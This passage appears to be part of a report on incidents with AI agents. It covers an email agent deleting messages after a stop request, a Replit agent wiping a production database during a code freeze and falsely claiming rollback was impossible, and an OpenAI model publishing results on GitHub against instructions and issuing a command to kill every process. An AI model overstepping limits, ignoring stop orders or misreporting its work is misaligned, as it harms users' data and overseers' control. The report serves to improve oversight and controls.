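Her explanation accounts for the first deletion better than the ones after 6:01, when a new instruction to stop was in the chat. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have received them and carried on; the screenshot is consistent with both. Either way, she needed a control on her phone that ends the process itself, because a chat message works only if the agent obeys it.

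The first sign of failure was a deletion without a recorded approval. A harness that stored the approval rule outside the conversation could have blocked that deletion. Weeks of success with the test inbox were weak evidence, because that inbox was apparently never large enough to trigger a summary.

Accounts of the damage differ, although all are based on Yue's posts. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports the loss of the entire inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports the loss of more than 200 emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. One command in the screenshot excludes newer emails and those on a list to keep, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

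### A code freeze that blocked nothing

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online software development platform. He had declared a freeze, under which the agent could not change anything without his permission. Judging by his posts, he returned for a new session and found the live database gone. Fortune (2025) reports that the database had held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

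Lemkin then asked about recovery, and the agent replied that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible in this case and that all versions of the database had been destroyed. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he reports that the rollback worked after all. This is the reverse of a false completion, because the agent reported that something couldn't be done when it could. If a user believes such a report and gives up, recoverable data may be lost permanently.

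Trying the rollback settled whether it would work. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that includes database changes, which was a reason to try it. But that passage refers to the development environment, so it left unclear whether the live database was covered. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

The freeze was only an instruction. It withdrew the agent's authority but not its access to the live database. The case therefore resembles unauthorized continuation, except that the project was still open. Lemkin could have tested the freeze by having the agent attempt a harmless change to the live database, which would have shown that the database was not frozen if the change went through. On 20 July he reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

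The deletion is well attested because both Lemkin and Replit confirmed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and that this should never be possible. He announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The other details, including a database of 4,000 invented people, come from Lemkin's posts and a video. The agent's explanation that it had panicked when its queries came back empty is poor evidence of the cause, because a model produces such explanations when asked and this agent had also been wrong about the rollback.

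### A result posted in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods and used only internally. In one evaluation, the model had to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the benchmark's own instructions, participants submit results as a pull request on the public site GitHub. The model found a real improvement and opened a pull request there, although OpenAI had meant to block outside access.

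The assigned result existed and was good, so a check of the result alone would have passed. The model's mistake was sending it to the wrong place. To catch this scope drift, a monitor would have had to compare each outgoing message with the assignment. The model spent about an hour working towards opening the pull request, which would have left time to step in.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six successive record submissions cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of them while another company was testing the model on the benchmark. The method worked, so nothing false spread, but a faulty result could have spread the same way.

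After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions and can pause the run for the user to inspect. In a replay of a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. OpenAI then restored limited access.

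OpenAI judged the actions that still got through to be minor. In one, several file searches had hung, and the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out before it ran. It could have killed healthy processes along with the stalled searches.

Outsiders can look up the pull request and the submissions that cite it, but they have only OpenAI's account of the pause, the replay and the severity ratings. OpenAI doesn't publish how many runs or incidents there were.

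### No clear case of silent reactivation

None of these accounts contains a clear case of a closed task that restarted without a decision to reopen it. Two come near.

Under pressure from a researcher, Ash agreed to leave the chat server and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it then answered whenever somebody new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to mute incoming messages, so each one triggered it again. But Ash had only said in the chat that it was done. Its owner had never closed anything, and later told it to stay.

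In the operator's system of twenty agents, a restart restored an old session instead of one that had been active three minutes earlier. To the user, the agent seemed to have forgotten its recent work. The cause was a stale record, as in a silent reactivation, but here the conversation was still open. Comparing the record with the newest transcript on disk would have shown the error.

A case like this could easily go unreported. If an agent reran a finished batch of invoices and paid a supplier twice, the company might treat the second payment as a bookkeeping error and never look at the agent's logs.

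Those logs may also be lost when a task is resumed. In the case of the empty branch, the resumed task at first reused the failed task's identifier and overwrote its logs, turn count, and start and end times. The developer could no longer reconstruct the first run, and now creates a new task for every resumption.
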